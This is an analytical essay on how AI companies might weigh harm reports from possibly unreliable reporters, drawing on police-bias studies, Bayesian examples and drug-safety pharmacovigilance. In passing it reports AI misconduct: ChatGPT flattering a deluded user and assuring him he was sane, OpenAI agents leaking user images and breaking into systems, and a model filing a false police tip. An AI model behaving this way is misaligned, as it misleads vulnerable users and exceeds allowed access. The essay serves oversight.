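The person reading a report can also be unreliable. *Police Officers' Attitudes Toward and Decisions About Persons With Mental Illness* (Watson, Corrigan and Ottati, 2004) describes a study in which 382 police officers in the Chicago area read a short story about a man who needed help, had suffered a crime, had witnessed one or was a suspect. Some versions said that he had schizophrenia, and others didn't mention his health. No version described symptoms, so the officers could react only to the label.

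The researchers expected the label to make the man less believable, but overall it did not. It lowered his credibility when he was a victim, raised it when he needed help, and made little difference when he was a witness or a suspect. They note that the victim's story, about a neighbour harassing him, resembled a paranoid delusion, so the officers may have been drawing on experience. The researchers still urge police to investigate such complaints before dismissing them.

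A companion paper, *Police Responses to Persons With Mental Illness* (2004), reports what the officers said they would do. On a scale from 1 to 5, officers who knew nothing of the victim's health rated their likelihood of warning the neighbour at 3.33, and officers who read that he had schizophrenia rated it at 2.60. When the man had witnessed a hit-and-run, officers who knew of his illness were less inclined to radio in his description of events at once (3.48 against 4.11) and more inclined to check it with other witnesses first (4.33 against 3.80). Checking is a reasonable response to doubt, but after a hit-and-run the delay gives the driver time to get away.

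*Attitudes of the police towards individuals with a known psychiatric diagnosis* (Mengual-Pujante, Morán-Sánchez and colleagues, 2022) used the same stories with 927 Spanish officers and added versions in which the man had depression. A diagnosis did not significantly affect his credibility in any role, even as a victim, but it did change other judgments, as it had in Chicago. When the man had schizophrenia, officers rated him as more dangerous (up from 2.24 to 2.56 out of 5), and their support for compelling him to have treatment rose from 2.22 to 3.20.

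The two experiments suggest that officers who learn that the victim has a mental illness become more concerned with his condition, but don't usually conclude that he is lying. The Chicago officers were also less likely to deal with the neighbour. Those who felt more pity for the victim were more inclined to take no action, though this is only a correlation. An AI company's reviewer could make a similar mistake by sending a kind reply and a crisis number to someone who reports dangerous advice, then closing the case without looking at the advice.

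Both experiments used written stories about minor incidents, and officers may behave differently on the street. Harm reports are also written, but they often show the symptoms that the researchers deliberately left out, so they could well affect a reader more than the word "schizophrenia" alone.

Doctors call a related mistake diagnostic overshadowing, which means blaming a patient's every complaint on a known mental illness. HealthDay's *Heart patients with depression often find ER delays* describes a study by Clare Atzema and colleagues of heart-attack patients in Ontario's emergency departments. Staff gave a low priority to 39% of the patients with a recorded history of depression and to 33% of the others. A history of asthma or chronic lung disease did not clearly lower a patient's priority. Atzema's team suggests that staff may have put the symptoms down to anxiety, but the study relied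 on hospital records, which don't show why nurses chose a given priority.

Depression doesn't always push patients down the queue. *Analysis of emergency department visits for all reasons by adults with depression* found that, across US emergency visits of every kind, 17.8% of patients with depression received one of the two most urgent ratings, compared with 11.9% of other patients. They were also more likely to need admission to hospital, so they may have been sicker on average. Atzema's comparison is fairer because all the patients had had heart attacks. The results are compatible if staff respond quickly to a psychiatric emergency but are slower to recognise a heart attack in someone they think of as a psychiatric patient. An AI company could similarly respond to a reporter's distress within minutes but overlook the fault they reported in the model.

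The Martha Mitchell effect is the mistake of taking a true claim for a delusion. Martha Mitchell, whose husband John ran Richard Nixon's 1972 re-election campaign, told journalists that people around the president were breaking the law. Nixon's circle encouraged the view that she was drunk or disturbed, but the Watergate investigations later confirmed much of what she had said. Clinicians can easily make this mistake because they must judge whether a belief is false and usually can't investigate it.

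A reader could easily have made the same mistake about the Pennsylvania user's complaint that ChatGPT kept promising human help. Unlike Martha Mitchell's doctors, an AI company can often look up the conversation. But it should not conclude from her story that strange claims are usually true, because people remember her for being right and have forgotten most of those who alleged conspiracies that did not exist.

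### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show roughly how much doubts about a reporter should affect the decision to investigate.

A company receives two reports that its model told someone to stop taking medication. Before considering who sent them, it estimates a 20% chance that each describes a real model failure, perhaps because one in five similar reports turned out to be correct. One reporter is clear-headed, and their account is 4 times as likely if the failure is real than if it is not. The other is deluded, so the ratio for their account is only 1.5.

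Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the account by the account's likelihood ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. For the clear-headed reporter, multiplying by 4 gives even odds, or 50%. For the deluded reporter, multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 4, or 27%.

The company is therefore nearly twice as confident in the clear-headed person's report. But suppose a check costs $50 of a reviewer's time and a missed failure costs $5,000, including harm to the reporter and other users. If a check always finds a real failure and prevents that loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a failure is above 1%, because 1% of $5,000 is $50. Checking the clear-headed person's report saves $2,500 on average, and checking the deluded person's saves about $1,360. The company should check both, and the reporters' credibility affects only which it checks first.

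In this example, probably no state of mind would justify ignoring a report. If the deluded reporter's account contained no information, the chance of a failure would stay at 20% and the check would still be well worth doing. For the account to lower that chance to 1%, it would have to be about 25 times as likely when the model had behaved properly as when it had failed. A confused person's account is unlikely to be such strong evidence against their own claim.

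### When credibility does decide

The result depends on the cheap check and the high starting chance. If the alleged failure is very rare, the reporter's state of mind can determine whether anyone looks:

| Chance before reading the account | After a clear-headed account | After a deluded account | Worth a $50 check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 27% | Both |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.75% | Only the clear-headed report |
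| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.15% | Neither |

With these costs, credibility affects whether a report deserves a check only when the starting chance is between about 0.25% and 0.67%. Above that range both reports deserve a check, and below it neither does. A company can't tell whether an allegation falls in this narrow range without measuring how often different allegations turn out to be true. It could do this by checking a random sample of reports, including some that its staff would have dismissed.

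Checking the most credible reports first causes more trouble when reviewers are scarce. Suppose the company receives 100 reports a day from clear-headed people and 100 from deluded people, with the chances from the original example, and can check only 100 a day. It checks all the reports from clear-headed people and finds 50 failures, but misses another 27 in the rest. More reports from clear-headed people arrive the next morning, so the company never gets to those from deluded people, even though the rule was only supposed to set the order of review.

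The company would set better priorities if it considered the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. If a missed failure would cost $10,000 in the deluded reporter's case and $5,000 in the other, the deluded reporter's case should go first, because 27% of $10,000 ($2,700) is more than 50% of $5,000 ($2,500). The order reverses once the harm in the deluded reporter's case is about 1.8 times as great. Someone who has stopped sleeping and stopped taking medication may well be in that much more danger than someone who writes calmly about the same advice. The company could also check a few reports from the bottom of the queue each day. Otherwise it would never learn whether its estimate of 1.5 was right.

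A check can cost more than $50, because reviewers may have to read private conversations, sometimes those of a person whom somebody else has accused. If the company valued that intrusion and the reviewer's time together at $2,000, a check would be justified only when the chance of a failure was at least 40%, and only the clear-headed report would qualify. Checks can also miss real failures. If they found only half of them, the original threshold of 1% would double to 2%. With the chat log, reviewers can check what the model wrote much more reliably than whether its reply caused an illness.

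The example also assumes that both reporters were equally likely to have met a faulty model. This may be wrong when the alleged failure is one that produces delusions. If a sycophantic model tends to make its users deluded, an unusually large share of deluded reporters will have encountered sycophancy. Suppose their starting chance is 40% instead of 20%. Applying the same weak likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises it to 50%, the same as the clear-headed reporter's figure. Reporters who were ill for other reasons, and whose delusions happen to be about AI, would lower the starting chance. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger, but a company that treats a delusion only as a reason for doubt is assuming the second one is.

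### Shortcuts for judging a report

Reviewers with a long queue will use quick signs of reliability instead of calculating likelihood ratios, and some of these signs have become less useful now that chatbots help people write.

A deluded person with a chatbot can write coherently about something that did not happen, so coherence is an unreliable sign that a report is true. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that ChatGPT helped Brooks draft his emails to security agencies and recommended that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn so that people would take him more seriously. His messages may therefore have looked most professional when he was most deluded. When Brooks's brother worried that Brooks was manic, ChatGPT reassured Brooks that he was not deluded because he had been methodical, had kept questioning himself and had asked for peer review. He had shown many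 of these signs of good judgment and was still wrong about the mathematics.

Specific detail is more useful, mainly because it makes a report easier to check. With a date and an approximate time, a reviewer can quickly find the right conversation. Such details add less to a report's credibility than they once did, since a chatbot can invent an exact figure as easily as a vague one. A chatbot may also alter what the user remembers. *A comprehensive review of auditory verbal hallucinations* lists leading questions among the things that can distort suggestible people's memories. A chatbot that agrees with a user and elaborates on the story could plausibly have a similar effect.

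Tone is better evidence of how a person feels than of what happened to them. It also affects the reader. In the Chicago experiment, officers who felt angry with the witness were less inclined to act on his account immediately or to verify it with others. A reviewer who dislikes an abusive message might likewise neither believe it nor check it. Shouting can still be evidence that someone needs a quick reply, whether or not the complaint is true.

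Gayer-Anderson and colleagues' figures suggest that a diagnosis deserves some weight, but it is a poor substitute for checking the report. Fisher and colleagues found no link between the severity of patients' symptoms and what they reported, so a reviewer has little basis for trusting mildly ill people and ignoring very ill ones. Support staff also can't diagnose anyone from an email. Marking down reporters who mention a diagnosis would penalise them for being honest and miss everyone who didn't mention theirs.

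Past reports help a company judge someone's reliability only if somebody investigated them. Some content platforms score users on the accuracy of their earlier flags, but a company that left five reports unchecked doesn't know whether any of them were wrong. The company may even have caused some of the repeat reports, since Brooks reportedly had to write several times before a person answered. Someone with a continuing problem will also send more reports than someone who had one bad conversation. Even a string of false allegations is mostly evidence about allegations of the same kind, so a person who has wrongly accused the company of reading their thoughts may still be right that the model recommended a dangerous drug dose.

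### Plausibility goes out of date

The last common shortcut is to ask whether the alleged event could have happened at all. This works badly for AI, because AI systems keep doing new things. In early 2025, someone who complained that OpenAI had an AI posting users' pictures online would have sounded paranoid. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents, which operate websites and other software by themselves, had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz report in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (2026) that the agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training. The company declined to say whether the images showed real people.

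OpenAI's staff were not well placed to recognise such a claim as true. By mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen incidents of agents behaving in undesirable ways, and the count was still rising as its teams searched their records. Outside researchers found many of them before OpenAI did, and several went unnoticed for months. People familiar with the company's investigation told Seetharaman and colleagues that it was locked down and unusually compartmentalised. A support worker could therefore have dismissed a correct report in good faith because nobody had told them that such incidents were happening.

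People who receive a warning from an AI company can face the same problem. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June 2026 and that the company disclosed this in September by emailing a general government inbox. A public servant who opened that email might understandably have taken it for a hoax.

An unreliable reporter can be an AI model. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). The company told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia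 police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The false tip looked ordinary, but the true explanation that an AI had sent it would have sounded absurd to many people. AI companies could also receive false reports from AI models, with no injured person behind them.

These cases show that some strange allegations are possible, though still unlikely. ChatGPT has close to a billion weekly users, and OpenAI disclosed 53 images, so most people who believe that it has published their photographs are probably mistaken. But if OpenAI has kept a list of the leaked images, it could check a complainant's picture against the list for very little money, which would make the check worthwhile even when the complaint is very unlikely to be true.

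Brooks's case shows why a reviewer should separate the plausibility of a subject from the evidence for a particular claim. On 13 May 2025 ChatGPT told him, "You've cracked 1024-bit keys." The subject was not absurd, because security experts already considered encryption keys of that length too weak. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models. Seetharaman and colleagues report that the agents exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities. After that disclosure, a reviewer could no longer reject Brooks's warning solely on the ground that AI could not help find serious security flaws.

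In 2025 there was a better reason to doubt that Brooks could crack keys. He could have proved it by cracking one that a stranger provided, but he had only simulations that worked according to ChatGPT. The Hugging Face break-in does not vindicate him, because it is not evidence for "chronoarithmics", the theory that he and ChatGPT had invented. He had given up that theory by the time he reported the harm to OpenAI. His report depended on what ChatGPT had told him, not on whether the theory was true, and the messages in his lawyers' complaint show that ChatGPT did tell him such things.

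## How does drug safety use reports that nobody can verify?

When Brooks complained about what ChatGPT had written to him, OpenAI could have checked the chat log. A drug company has no comparable record of whether a patient took the tablets, what else they took that week or how ill they already were. It still needs patients' reports, because the trials before a drug's approval usually involve too few people to reveal a rare side effect. Pharmacovigilance, the collection and study of suspected side effects after a drug is on sale, therefore relies heavily on reports that nobody can fully check.

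More than 170 countries share such reports through a World Health Organization (WHO) programme, according to *Data-Driven Identification of Factors That Influence the Quality of Adverse Event Reports*. The reports go into VigiBase, a database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs for WHO. The people who run such systems record what each reporter suspects and then see whether other people suspect the same thing. For the most part, they don't try to decide whether each reporter is right.

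### From an email to a database

Suppose a woman emails the maker of a sleeping tablet: "I'm 52. Two weeks after I started your tablets my skin went yellow. The neighbours know, because they listen through the wall."

Drug companies in the European Union handle such a message under the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard that the European Medicines Agency has adopted. A report needs four things before a company can pass it to a regulator: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug, and an event or other observation, such as an overdose. The woman's email has all four, since one person can be both patient and reporter.

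In drug safety, calling a patient or reporter "identifiable" means only that a real person exists. An age or a sex is enough to identify a patient, and a reporter can stay anonymous if the company knows that the person is real. A username alone is not enough, and neither is a message that "twenty patients" fell ill, until the company finds out something about each of them. These rules help keep out invented patients and stop staff from counting the same patient twice, but they don't filter out reports from people who are mistaken. AI companies may need a similar test, now that an AI model has sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

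If a patient reports on her own initiative that her skin turned yellow after she took some tablets, the company must treat this as a suspected side effect, even if she offers no proof and doesn't say what caused it. The same applies to reports from friends, relatives and legal representatives. An older version of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, which contains the EU's detailed rules, already required companies to treat consumers' reports this way, whether or not a doctor later confirmed them. Companies had until 18 September 2026 to adopt the new international standard, according to EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026), and the EU's own rules still apply wherever the standard leaves a matter to local regulators.

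Company staff must keep the woman's own words. They can ask her questions, but they should not add their inferences to her account, and they must clearly label any company opinion as the company's. They then code the report by translating it into terms from a standard medical dictionary. "My skin went yellow" becomes "jaundice", so a computer can count it with other people's reports of jaundice.

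Some drugs can cause delusions, so the sentence about the neighbours, which makes the woman hard to believe, may describe a second side effect. It may also be true, or be unrelated to the tablets. A busy coder might leave it out as irrelevant, and the possible side effect would go unrecorded. An AI company has even more reason to keep such sentences. If it summarised the North Carolina complaint about a stolen "soulprint" as a request for compensation, it would lose the best evidence that the writer was unwell.

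The company next asks the woman for any missing details, such as when she started the tablets, whether she has stopped, what else she takes, and whether a doctor has tested her liver. Companies can't pursue every report equally, so EMA gives the highest priority to those that are both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it kills or endangers the patient, puts them in hospital, disables them, causes a birth defect, or is comparably important in a doctor's judgement. It is unexpected if the drug's label does not mention it. The reporter's credibility is not one of the criteria. A report that is serious and unexpected generally has to reach the regulator within 15 days, even if the woman has not answered by then.

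### Did the tablets cause it?

A medically trained assessor can now judge how likely it is that the tablets caused the jaundice. WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre define six categories for this judgement. *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* and *The West Africa Lassa fever Consortium pre-positioned protocol* both reproduce them. The right-hand column below roughly adapts the categories to the case of a user who developed a delusion while using a chatbot.

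| Category | Evidence about a drug | Rough counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping, and an objective or well-recognised effect; the effect returns on restarting, if that test is necessary | Hardly ever attainable, because no objective test can trace a delusion to a chatbot |
| Probable | Reasonable timing and recovery after stopping; other explanations are unlikely | The delusion began during heavy use and faded afterwards, and no illness or drug is likely to explain it |
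| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain it | The timing fits, but the user had also stopped taking their medication |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and there are other plausible explanations | The delusion was fully formed before the first conversation |
| Conditional | More information is needed or on its way | The company is waiting for a doctor's account |
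| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it | The accounts conflict and the log no longer exists |

The link between the woman's tablets and her jaundice is "possible" if gallstones could also explain it. It becomes "probable" if tests make gallstones unlikely and the jaundice clears after she stops the tablets. Her report belongs in the database in both cases.

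These categories depend on the assessor's judgement, and WHO deliberately avoids giving explicit instructions. The Naranjo algorithm is an alternative that adds up points for the answers to ten questions. A systematic review in 2008 found 34 methods of assessing causality, and there is still no agreement about which is best, according to *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*. An AI company that adopted the six categories would give its reviewers a common vocabulary, but it should not expect them to agree on every case.

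The most informative evidence often comes from stopping the drug and starting it again. If a patient's jaundice clears when she stops taking the drug, doctors call this a positive dechallenge. If it returns when she restarts, they call it a positive rechallenge. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* ranks a positive rechallenge among the strongest evidence that a drug caused an event. A positive dechallenge is weaker evidence because some illnesses come and go on their own, and it is impossible to interpret if the patient also received treatment for the symptoms.

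Doctors rarely restart a drug that may have injured someone. *Drug induced pancreatitis* reviewed 713 published cases in which a drug may have inflamed the pancreas. Most of the patients never had a rechallenge (a second trial of the drug), often because their doctors thought it unethical. The inflammation came back in 182 of 190 rechallenges, or 96%, but the true rate may be lower, since a doctor has more reason to publish a case when the illness returns.

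Some patients restart the drug without asking anyone. *Correlation versus Causation* examined 226 reports of liver and bile problems in people who took the painkiller flupirtine. Fifteen had taken it again, mostly without medical supervision. In 13 of the 14 whose outcome was known, the problem returned or got worse. Restarting the drug was risky, but it tested whether flupirtine was the cause. The same study shows how a dechallenge, which means stopping the drug to see whether the problem goes away, can mislead. Another 59 reports did not mention what other medicines the patient was taking, and in at least 32 of these the patient recovered after stopping flupirtine. But people in pain often take several painkillers, and these patients may have stopped them all at once.

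The same confusion is likely when someone stops using a chatbot. A user who enters hospital may lose access to their phone, start medication and get a full night's sleep on the same day, so it's hard to tell which of these helped them recover. A company can't ethically send a recovered user back to the chatbot to see whether the delusion returns, but it can ask whether they went back anyway and what happened. It can also give the same version of the model the same messages and check whether it repeats the alleged reply. That would be evidence about the model's behaviour, but not about whether the behaviour made anyone ill.

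Regulators can act without evidence from dechallenges (stopping the drug to see whether the effect goes away) or rechallenges (restarting it to see whether the effect returns). *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* found that this evidence generally did not determine whether a drug's official product information changed. When it was present, the effect was more likely to be added to the list of known side effects, but it made no clear difference to whether prescribers got a special warning. According to the paper, a common and minor side effect may need no warning even when its cause is well established, while a life-threatening one may need prompt action from prescribers. Likewise, if an AI's reply tells people to stop their medication, the company could correct it before establishing that anyone was harmed by following it.

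### Where a chatbot differs from a drug

For a chatbot, the four minimum items would be a real person who was affected, a real reporter, the model, and what happened. When a user reports a delusion, the company needs to record both what the model allegedly wrote and what happened to the user. This differs from a drug report of jaundice, where nobody usually asks whether the tablet behaved as expected.

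Drug companies also record some mistakes that injured nobody. A pharmacist may pick up the wrong medicine and notice in time, and in some countries the company must report even this near miss to the regulator. If a chatbot tells a man to stop taking his pills and he ignores it, he is unharmed, but the next user might obey. An AI company that opened a case only when somebody was hurt would discard his report.

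Brooks made his first report inside ChatGPT, by asking it to tell OpenAI what had happened. Under EMA's standard, a drug company must regularly search the websites and apps it controls for reports of side effects, and its deadline starts on the day a user posts enough information there. If a similar rule applied to chatbots, Brooks's report would have counted as received by OpenAI as soon as he typed it. The rule could not simply be copied, because searching every user's conversations would mean relying on software and intruding on a great deal of private writing. But a company could reasonably look at least for messages asking the chatbot to pass on a complaint.

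The comparison with drugs also fails in places because an AI product can change while keeping its name. A regulator approves a drug with a defined composition, so a tablet sold in March should be the same as one sold in May. OpenAI changed the model behind the name ChatGPT twice in a few days in April 2025, when it released version HH and then went back to version GG. A report that names only "ChatGPT" is about as specific as one that names only "painkillers". Most users don't know which version they had, but the company can look it up from the date and the account.

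The dose is also hard to define. Hours of use are easy to count, but one reply telling someone that they are not hallucinating may do more damage than a week of help with spreadsheets. Unlike patients taking the same tablet, two users of the same model receive different things, partly because they write different things to it.

Unlike a drug company, an AI company has the chat log and knows how many people used each version. Drug-safety databases don't show how many people took each drug, so analysts have to compare reports with other reports.

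### Comparing one version with the others

A large number of reports may mean that a drug is dangerous, or only that many people take it. *A Pharmacovigilance Study Regarding the Risk of Antibiotic-Associated Clostridioides difficile Infection* warns that reports in EudraVigilance, the EU's database, can't by themselves establish that a drug caused an event or how likely the event is. Analysts therefore look for disproportionality, where a kind of harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which divides the first share by the second.

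In an invented example, an AI company has received 1,000 reports about its new model version and 12,000 about all its other versions:

| | Delusion-related reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other versions | 60 | 12,000 | 0.5% |

The ratio is 3% divided by 0.5%, or 6. If delusions made up the same share of reports about the new version as about the others, the company would expect five such reports instead of 30. This is a signal, so the company should investigate, but it does not mean the new version is six times as dangerous.

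Chance is an unlikely explanation with numbers this large. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for random variation, runs from about 3.9 to 9.3. If the company had only three delusion-related reports out of 100 for the new version, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would run from about 1.9 to 19.

The company can calculate the ratio without knowing which reporters to believe. Suppose only 40% of the delusion-related reports are accurate, whichever version they concern. That leaves 12 accurate ones among the new version's 1,000 reports and 24 among the other versions' 12,000. The shares fall to 1.2% and 0.2%, but the ratio is still 6 because removing the inaccurate reports shrinks both shares in the same proportion.

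Some unreliable reports make a real difference between versions look smaller. Suppose that, for every version, 0.4% of all reports come from people whose delusions have nothing to do with the model. These make up four of the 30 reports about the new version and 48 of the 60 about the others. Without them, the company has 26 reports out of 1,000 for the new version and 12 out of 12,000 for the others, and the ratio rises from 6 to 26. People whose delusions happen to be about AI would therefore tend to make a faulty version harder to detect, as long as they complain about every version at the same rate.

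The calculation fails when reports about one version are less reliable than reports about the rest. If only three of the 30 reports about the new version were accurate (10%), compared with 36 of the 60 about the others (60%), both shares would be 0.3% and the ratio would be 1. Inaccurate reports would then account for the whole signal, but that requires a large gap in accuracy. The company can look for one by checking a random sample of reports from each group against the logs.

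Publicity can have the same effect even if every reporter is honest. Suppose the new version is no worse than the others and has five delusion-related reports out of 1,000. A newspaper then runs a story about it, and 25 more people report delusions. The new version now has 30 such reports out of 1,025, so the ratio rises to 5.9 although the model has not changed. This is stimulated reporting, a rise in reports caused by publicity or litigation rather than more harm. All 25 people may be describing their experiences accurately, but users of the older versions may have had just as many bad experiences without a news story to prompt them to report.

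Companies should not discard stimulated reports, meaning those prompted by publicity. EMA requires drug companies to handle them like unprompted patient reports. Publicity may be how an injured person first learns that they can report the injury. The AI company can instead calculate the ratio from reports that arrived before the news story, or from countries where few people read it. If the ratio is 6 in those reports too, the story did not create the signal.

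A flood of unrelated complaints can hide a signal. If the new version also had a billing fault, and 5,000 users complained about it, the 30 delusion-related reports would make up only 0.5% of its 6,000 reports. The ratio would drop to 1 even though users were no safer. An AI company can avoid this problem by calculating reports per user, because it knows how many people used each version. If 10 million people used the new version and 120 million used the others for the same length of time, the new version has 3 delusion-related reports per million users, compared with 0.5 for the others. Billing complaints don't affect these rates, though publicity would still distort them.

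Repeat messages can distort either calculation. If one man sent 26 of the 30 messages, the company has heard from five people, and their share of the new version's reports is about 0.5%. A mother and her son may also report the same breakdown in very different words. The company should link messages about the same case and keep all of them, because each may contain details the others leave out.

Comparing versions of a model can't reveal a fault that they all share. In April 2025, a comparison of HH with GG could have shown that HH flattered users more, but it would have made GG look safe. Drug-safety analysts can compare a drug with thousands of others from different companies because the reports go into the same database. An AI company that sees only its own reports can't tell whether all its models are unusually harmful. To find out, it would need to share coded reports with its competitors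 or a regulator.

### Reports with missing details

Many reports in VigiBase leave out information that an assessor would want. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre measures how complete each report is with vigiGrade, a score between 0 and 1. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* lists the ten items the score covers: the type of report, the country, who reported, the patient's age and sex, the reason for treatment, the dose, the time between starting the drug and the reaction, the outcome, and whether there is a written description. A report with all ten scores 1. *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* explains that missing items lower the score, and that those that matter most for judging causality lower it most.

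Suppose a missing onset time halves a report's score, and each missing age, sex or outcome removes 30% of what remains. A report that lacked all four would score 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.17.

Drug safety reports usually score low for completeness. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* cites a study by Bergvall and colleagues in which only 13% of 3.3 million VigiBase reports from 2007 to 2012 scored above 0.8. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* gives an average of 0.35 for reports before 2015 and 0.38 since. Regulators around the world still rely on VigiBase, so an AI company has little excuse for ignoring a harm report just because half the form is blank.

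The Centre also considers completeness when deciding which combinations of drug and reaction to examine first. Its ranking method, vigiRank, combines whether a combination is reported more often than expected with how many reports are well documented, recent or include a written description, and how many countries they come from. Dozens of sparse reports can still draw attention to a combination, but a few detailed ones give it a better chance of ranking high.

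A completeness score could easily penalise people who are too unwell to fill in a form. According to *Vigi4Eudra-score*, vigiGrade measures whether selected information is present in a report's structured fields, such as those for age and dose. The woman with yellow skin gave her age and the time of onset in the body of her email. If nobody copies them into those fields, her report will seem much less complete than it is. Someone who has been awake for three days may leave out even more, so a company that answered the most complete reports first could leave the most urgent until last.

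A high score also doesn't mean that a report is true. The Washington complaint would probably score well on a chatbot version of vigiGrade because it gives exact figures, even if ChatGPT invented them.

An AI company can reduce the penalty by scoring the case after its staff add what the company already knows. They can usually get the model version and the length of the conversation from the log. The information still missing will mostly be about the user's life, such as whether they have slept or stopped taking medication. A low score at that point is a reason to contact the reporter or a relative, and it should not count against the reporter's honesty.

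Doctors and patients also leave out different things. A doctor can recognise jaundice and order a blood test, but only the patient knows for certain whether she took the tablets. Professionals often know even less about a patient's chatbot use than about her medication. A psychiatrist can describe a patient's delusion accurately without knowing that a chatbot was involved. A company that waited for a doctor to confirm each report would learn more about the illness but might learn nothing about the conversation with the chatbot.

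Professionals often fail to report at all. The Amalia Children's Hospital in the Netherlands sent Lareb, the national drug-safety centre, between seven and nine reports a year from 2016 to 2018. *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* describes a system the hospital later introduced, in which a support team completed the forms. This system produced 51 reports in a year, 44 of them about reactions that were serious, uncommon or both. Hospital staff reported several times as often when somebody else filled in the form, so a distressed chatbot user probably needs the same help.

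## Which drug harms were missed, or imagined, because of who reported them?

Until 2003, the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects, accepted them from health professionals but not from patients. Medawar and Herxheimer (2003), in *A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users*, quote the regulator's explanation that "medical interpretation of the suspected reaction is vital". A patient whose doctor misinterpreted or didn't believe in a symptom could not report it to the scheme directly. Two suspected harms of the antidepressant paroxetine show some of what the scheme lost by excluding patients' reports.

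### Paroxetine and the "electric head"

Paroxetine, an SSRI antidepressant like Prozac, went on sale in the UK in 1991 as Seroxat. In October 2002, about 4.4 million people watched a critical documentary about it in the BBC series Panorama, and 1,374 emails followed. Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues (2002), in *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs*, analysed these emails along with 862 messages from a website where users discussed coming off the drug.

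Many writers described electric shocks inside the head, often with a whooshing sensation, after they stopped the drug or missed a dose. Some called it "electric head". One wrote that their eyes felt jumpy when they looked from side to side, but their doctor insisted it was only their anxiety coming back. Other patients had brain scans, or treatment for conditions such as ear infections and vertigo.

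The emails were poor evidence by the usual standards. Most gave no age, dose or diagnosis, and the writers had just watched a programme attacking paroxetine. But 40% of the emails that were positive about the drug also reported significant withdrawal problems. People who believed the drug had saved their lives had little reason to invent a complaint about it.

The regulator, now called the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), had noticed withdrawal problems early. In February 1993 its newsletter told doctors about 78 Yellow Cards describing them, with symptoms "including dizziness, sweating, nausea, insomnia, tremor and confusion". Medawar and Herxheimer later obtained the regulator's data and found that five of the first 78 withdrawal reports mentioned electric shocks, while only three mentioned insomnia, three tremor and two confusion. Some doctors had therefore passed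 on what their patients told them about electric shocks, but the newsletter did not mention the symptom.

Coding largely hid the electric shocks that patients reported during withdrawal. Staff recorded most of them as "paraesthesia", the medical term for tingling or numbness, which also covers a foot that has gone to sleep. They recorded a few as "injury and poisoning", as if the patients had an electrical injury. They coded four other withdrawal reports as "travel sickness".

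MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2004), a letter replying to these criticisms, accepts that "paraesthesia" did not accurately reflect what people had reported. The agency corrected the reports filed as electrical injuries and said it would ask the organisation that maintains the medical dictionary for a better term. It defended "travel sickness" because its database had automatically translated "motion sickness" that way, which suggests that coders can follow the rules and still lose the meaning of a report.

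Paroxetine had attracted far more withdrawal reports than any other drug in the scheme. That count was a sign of something unusual, but it didn't measure how severe the reactions were. The regulator's published analysis concluded that they were generally rare and mild, although Medawar and Herxheimer point out that the regulator had classified only 20% as mild, with 60% moderate and 20% severe. The regulator also had no firm basis for calling the reactions rare, since professionals probably report fewer than one in ten of the reactions they should.

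The official position changed in December 2004, nearly 12 years after the newsletter. The Committee on Safety of Medicines' *Report of the CSM Expert Working Group* concluded that all SSRIs may cause withdrawal reactions and that some are severe and disabling. It advised patients to reduce the dose gradually over several weeks. It did not accept all of the critics' claims, and found no clear evidence that SSRIs cause dependence as psychiatrists define it. But it described the patients' accounts as valuable, and those accounts prompted the manufacturer to rewrite the leaflet in the box and test it on users.

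### A side effect that looks like the illness

Paroxetine's suspected effect on suicidal thoughts was much harder to judge, because depression alone can cause them. When a patient becomes suicidal in the first week of treatment, the doctor may blame the illness, and may also blame it for the patient's suspicion of the tablets. The harm can then make the person reporting it seem unreliable, as it can when a chatbot user reports a delusion.

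Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues compared the Panorama emails with about a decade of Yellow Cards on the drug:

| What the report described | Panorama emails | Yellow Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 13 | 21 |
| Attempted suicide | 47 | 49 |
| Thoughts of violence or self-harm | 92 | 2 |

The two sources contain similar numbers of attempted suicides, which a hospital or family can hardly overlook, but vastly different numbers of reports of suicidal thoughts, which only the patient can observe. The programme may explain part of that gap, because it had suggested a link between the drug and such thoughts. Patients may also prefer not to tell a doctor about them. Medawar and Herxheimer suggest that some feared losing their driving licence or their liberty.

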